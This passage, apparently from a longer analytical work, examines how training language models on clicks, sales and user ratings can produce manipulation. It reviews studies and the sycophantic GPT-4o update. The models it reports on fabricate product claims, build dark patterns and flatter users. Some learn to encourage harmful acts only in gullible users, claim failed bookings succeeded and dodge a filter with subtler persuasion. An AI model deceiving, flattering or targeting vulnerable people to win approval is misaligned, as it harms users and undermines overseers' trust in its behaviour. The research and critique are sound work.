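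This makes it more believable that nobody planned a manipulative tactic or even saw it, but it is a weaker excuse for not looking. Researchers have warned in print that rewarding clicks or approval can teach a model to manipulate, so a developer who knows of the risk, rewards sales and never checks how the model makes them may be reckless in Baron's sense.

### Situations that training never tested

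After a headline wins a test, the publisher uses it in much the same form and for much the same purpose. A trained model also has to answer questions unlike any in its training, and its success in training may be a poor guide to how it will answer them.

To demonstrate this, Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model and trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The model played each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions differed only in their labels.

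The researchers created the two characters on purpose and do not expect ordinary failures to look much like this. But the experiment shows that training can spread a behavior it never rewarded. In Elliott Sober's terms, there was selection *for* answering A questions correctly and only selection *of* refusing B questions. The refusals spread because they were part of Alice's character, much as red became more common among marbles that a filter had sorted by shape.

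A model could also carry a manipulative tactic from training into new situations. If it is rewarded for sales, it might learn to hurry customers who ask about coats and, after its release, hurry a patient who asks about an operation. Its success in selling coats this way would help explain why it pressures the patient, but training would not have tested whether pressure works on patients or how it affects them.

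### Whether a trained habit has a function

Theories of function disagree most about things that are modified without being copied. Ruth Millikan holds that a thing has a direct function only if it is a copy of earlier things that had the relevant effect. Roloff reports Justin Garson's objection that her theory cannot cover behavior that an animal learns through reward. Her defenders can answer that a new thing gets a derived function from the mechanism that produced it. The shop's model's habit of writing "Only 2 left" would then get its function from the training procedure, whose own function is to raise the reward. The habit's function would be to bring in sales, but not necessarily to mislead customers.

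Theories that base functions on people's plans lead to a similar answer, since the developers planned to increase sales. On Robert Cummins's theory, the habit's current contribution to the shop's revenue can count as its function, however the model acquired the habit.

In Garson's own theory, things have functions if they outlast others because of what they do, and he thinks trial-and-error learning is enough to create a function. His example is a baby who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. The tendency to cry piercingly gains the function of attracting the father's attention, although nothing has copied it. A model's tendency to write false stock notices could gain a function in the same way if training strengthened it because the notices produced clicks. Garson also holds that functions don't depend on what anyone thinks about them, so the developers'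 ignorance would make no difference.

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, also requires the competing things to affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. The messages of a softmax policy seem to meet this condition, because their probabilities add up to 100 percent, so one can rise only if others fall. A model's tendencies are less clearly separate things that persist, since they share parameters and training may change several at once. Bourrat (2021) describes Garson's theory as extending to cases where selection is simple sorting. Sorting describes the simplified model of Barzdukas and colleagues well, because the policies stay fixed and only their shares change. It describes training less well when many small changes turn a mild exaggeration into a false claim.

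Even under Garson's theory, training a model on text alone gives little reason to call a tactic's manipulative effect its function. The model's tendency to write false notices grew stronger because such notices matched what people had written. If that gives the tendency a function, the function is to match human text, and any effect on readers is a side effect.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed another account of how brains represent the world. For Shea (2018), a system's task functions are outcomes that it produces robustly and that some process has stabilized. An outcome is robust if the system produces it from different inputs and in a range of circumstances. The stabilizing process can be natural selection, a contribution to the organism's survival, learning from feedback or, in artifacts, intentional design. The waggle dance of bees qualifies because bees perform it in many conditions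 and hives that danced gathered more nectar. In a reply to critics, Shea explains that task functions determine which of a system's outputs count as successes.

Reinforcement learning is learning from feedback, so a trained model can plausibly have task functions that nobody intended. A model that gets hesitant, hurried and suspicious visitors to buy by answering each of them differently produces sales robustly, as a task function requires. The shop's old notice did not, because it showed the same three words to everyone. Misleading visitors could also be a task function if the model does it in many different ways and if the false beliefs brought in the rewards.

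The developers could test what the model had learned by blocking the words "Only 2 left" without further training. If the model then wrote fewer stock notices, it had probably learned only a phrase. If it switched to other false claims, such as "Selling fast" or "Three people are looking at this", it would be more plausible that training had taught it to create false urgency.

The answer would also affect how to interpret the case of the patient whom the model hurries into an operation. If the model has one general habit of creating false urgency, that habit could keep its function in the new setting. If it has learned separate habits for different subjects, the habit that affects the patient was never rewarded, so its effect on him would have no function under either Garson's theory or Shea's.

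## Language models trained or chosen by audience response

Language models can write manipulative copy before anyone has trained them on clicks or sales, so researchers have to compare a model before and after that training to find out what the training adds.

### Dark patterns that nobody asked for

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to write code for 15 ordinary parts of a shopping website, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a membership cancellation page. Four people with a background in interaction design then examined the 1,080 results for dark patterns. When the request didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5 percent of the results contained at least one. The share rose to about 68 percent when the request included business goals such as maximizing sales, and fell only to 46.7 percent when it included principles of user-centered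 design.

The count is broad enough to include sign-up forms without a privacy policy and buttons whose colors play on emotion, which many people wouldn't call deceptive. But when the researchers asked the models to explain their designs, some of the explanations were frank. One reason given for using red was to "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales."

No customer used these pages, so customers' responses to them can't explain the dark patterns. The most likely explanation is that the models learned dark patterns from web pages, including designs that shops had kept because they increased sales, and from advice on how to build such pages. In an earlier study by Krauß and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, 20 people made shop pages with ChatGPT, and every page contained at least one dark pattern.

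However, the models didn't reproduce the mix of dark patterns that real shops use. Social pressure and urgency, including low-stock notices, made up 91 percent of the dark patterns in the crawl of 11,000 human-made shops, but only 14 percent of those in the models' designs. Visual tricks and hidden information made up 5.6 percent in the shops and 63.2 percent in the models' designs. The crawl searched for text and missed most tricks of color and layout, which explains part of the gap. The models may also have learned more from design advice than from shops. The idea that red creates urgency could come from a marketing guide whose author never tested it, so a model that learned it there wouldn't necessarily be copying a tactic that survived because it worked.

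Models also deceive one another in business without being trained on audience response. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models traded in a competitive simulation and exchanged 2,583 emails. The main classifier labeled 12.6 percent of the emails misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements of fact. Nobody had designed the simulation to provoke such emails. Models were more likely to send them when they were low on inventory or had just received one.

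### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta has trained a model on the responses of real people. Its advertising tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, the advertiser chooses which to run, and Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained a model called AdLlama for this tool:

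1. They collected about 7 million pairs of ads written by people. The ads in each pair had the same image and targeting but different text, and Facebook had shown each ad at least 2,000 times.
2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which text in a pair had the higher click-through rate.
3. They used a policy gradient method to make AdLlama more likely to write text that the reward model scored highly. They subtracted points for long texts and for moving too far from the model's earlier habits.

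The reward model picked the better text in only about 57 percent of new pairs. Some of the winners in its training data must have won by chance, since 2,000 showings are too few to tell similar ads apart. As with Upworthy's headlines, a weak preference can still change what gets written if it is applied to enough examples.

For ten weeks in early 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The click-through rate was about 3.3 percent with AdLlama and 3.1 percent with the other model. That is a relative gain of 6.7 percent, though the data are compatible with anything from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad variations, which suggests they liked what it wrote.

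The study measured clicks, showings, and the numbers of ads and variations, but not whether the text was true or whether people were glad they had clicked. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that training for clicks may not account for creativity, tone and the variety of ads that users see, but they don't mention honesty among the limitations. So the gain in clicks might have come from clearer writing, from exaggeration or from both. To find out, independent raters could compare both models' suggestions with the advertiser's original text and count the unsupported claims each model had added.

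The researchers noticed that after a certain number of training steps, the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. They chose an earlier version of AdLlama using another reward model and a small number of human judgments. This check can catch bad writing, but a well-written ad that misleads people might pass it.

AdLlama learned from ads that people had already written, so it could adopt their successful tactics. Jiang and colleagues suggest that later versions could also learn from the results of their own ads and discover formats missing from the old data. A model trained that way could develop a manipulative tactic that no copywriter had tried. Advertisers would still have to approve each text, but they might not recognize the tactic.

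### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried to measure deception. They trained two small, freely available language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The title refers to competitive success that makes models less aligned, meaning that they behave less as people want them to.

In the sales experiment, a model read a product description from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches for the product. The researchers instructed it to stay true to the description. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 shoppers, each with a short biography. The sample biographies include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each shopper commented on both pitches and had to choose one to buy from. The researchers discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model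 to write more like the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' comments.

The procedure resembles the hypothetical shop's A/B test, because an audience chooses between finished messages and the losing one is discarded. Gradient descent is used only afterwards, to train the model to imitate the winners. The other two experiments worked the same way, with politicians' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions.

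El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. They also report that disinformation rose by 22.3 percent alongside a 4.9 percent gain in vote share, and by 188.6 percent alongside a 7.5 percent gain in engagement.

The gains were measured in contests between the trained model and the original, in which evenly matched models would each win 50 percent. The best sales model won 56.3 percent, and the "6.3 percent" gain is the difference. Total sales couldn't rise, because every shopper had to buy exactly one product.

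The increases in deception, by contrast, are relative to a low starting rate. The first two pairs of figures also combine results from different models or training methods, so no single model produced both the gain and the increase. The table lists each model's results together. "Winners" marks models trained only on winning messages, and "comments" marks models also trained to predict the audience's comments.

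| Task | Model and training | Contests won | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, winners | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen, winners | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama, comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen, comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
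| Social media | Llama, comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In the largest increase, 188.6 percent, the number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's posts also won more contests after training, but fewer of them contained what the researchers counted as disinformation.

### How the study scored deception

A larger model, GPT-4o, did the flagging. For sales pitches, it checked for conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in business. In one flagged example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

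GPT-4o counted a message as "disinformation" if it contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the source. For example, one post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. This rule would also count an accurate number taken from another source, but it would not catch an invented endorsement without a number.

The researchers checked 20 examples of each kind of problem by hand. GPT-4o agreed with them on 18 of 20 for every kind except posts that encouraged unsafe behavior, where it agreed on 16. But this sample is too small to measure rare errors well. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest pitches, it would have about an 82 percent chance of making no mistake on ten of them. False alarms at that rate could account for most of the flagged sales pitches.

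The 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing is especially fragile. GPT-4o scored the pitches three times. In the first round it flagged 18 from the original Llama model and 28 from the trained one, but in each of the other two rounds it flagged 26 from both. The increase for Qwen's social media posts was nearly the same in all three rounds.

Deception also can't explain most of the trained models' success if GPT-4o's counts are roughly right. Training raised the number of flagged posts from Qwen on social media by about 3.1 per hundred. Even if each of those extra posts had won every contest instead of half, they would account for only about 1.6 points of a 7.5-point gain. For the Llama sales model trained on comments, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points out of 5.9.

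The training therefore selected models that invented more, but perhaps not because they invented more. The audience may have preferred lively, specific writing, and models that write this way may also make up more details. Or further training of any kind may have made the models less faithful to their sources. Researchers could test the second possibility by training a model on randomly chosen messages instead of winners. They could also check whether the flagged messages won more often than similar ones without invented details.

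### What a simulated audience cannot show

The simulated shoppers never received the products, so they couldn't discover that a case wasn't silicone and return it. Real people can also know or look up facts that a message gets wrong. El and Zou point out that real people might therefore punish fabrication, which could reduce the misalignment.

One model played all 20 people, and it may have favored writing in its own style whatever their biographies said. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) supports this concern. In simulated social networks that mixed four models, the choice of model explained 31.7 percent of the variation in engagement, compared with 5.6 percent for the personas.

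El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0 percent and populist language in campaign statements rose by 19.3 percent. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly, so the effect of training for an audience depends partly on the audience.

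The persuasive gain carried over to people in one test. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions by the original Llama model with descriptions by the version trained on comments, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, but they didn't spend any money. The result shows that training on simulated shoppers can make copy more appealing to people, but not that the false claims made it more appealing.

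*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded only persuasion led to misaligned behavior nobody had asked for, and that safeguards could reduce it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in models trained on simulated bargaining, and warns that the same could happen outside the laboratory if developers train agents to make as much money as possible.

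### Learning which users to mislead

An earlier experiment showed how a model can learn to manipulate only the people who are susceptible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

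The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users reward encouragement. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage these users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when no one was described as gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

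The model got the most approval by treating the two groups differently, although no one had told it to look for vulnerable people. A shop could likewise sell more by showing a guilt-inducing message only to customers who respond to it. Tests of average behavior could easily miss this difference in treatment. On standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

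Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. In another setting, ticket bookings failed with an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that they had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies about bookings stopped, but the model began using a subtler tactic that the filter missed: it talked users out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

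The users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice, and they admit that some of their settings were unrealistic. They argue that the danger doesn't require most people to reward bad advice, since a small minority was enough. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions.

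### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Training had made the model more flattering, and OpenAI then approved the update based partly on A/B tests.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. The company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

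OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. However, the company called this an early assessment and didn't isolate their effect.

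Before release, the finished model generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test compared whole models. It didn't produce the flattery, but a flattering model could do well in it because people liked its answers. The same preference could therefore favor flattery twice, first when users' ratings shaped the model and again when their responses in the test helped get it released.

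By OpenAI's account, the company intended to learn from users' ratings and release a model that users liked, not one that would validate their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse. But even if nobody expected this update to cause sycophancy, OpenAI knew of the general risk. It had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had published guidelines against sycophancy in its models.

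According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a New York Times investigation found that a version of ChatGPT called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for its behavior reportedly found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers put the engagement figures first. OpenAI's own account, however, says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

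OpenAI's version is that the managers overlooked a vague warning about an effect they hadn't foreseen, while the newspaper reported that they knew about the flattery and accepted it. Even if the newspaper is right, they would have intended to use flattery to bring people back only if they thought it was why people returned. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists as open questions what the company knew beforehand and who approved the release. It also quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the model's written instructions had unintended effects on its behavior, so training may not have been the only cause.

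Some of the flattery fits the loose definition of manipulation well. Praise for a business plan is useful if it depends on the plan's quality, but someone who knew that the model would praise almost any plan would have little reason to trust the praise. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the praise was deserved, because the user may give it before finding out whether the plan was any good.

The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cases can't simply be blamed on a version that was in use for only a few days. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI later brought back a warmer tone because users missed it. A warm tone needn't involve flattery, but by then the company could no longer say it hadn't foreseen the risk.
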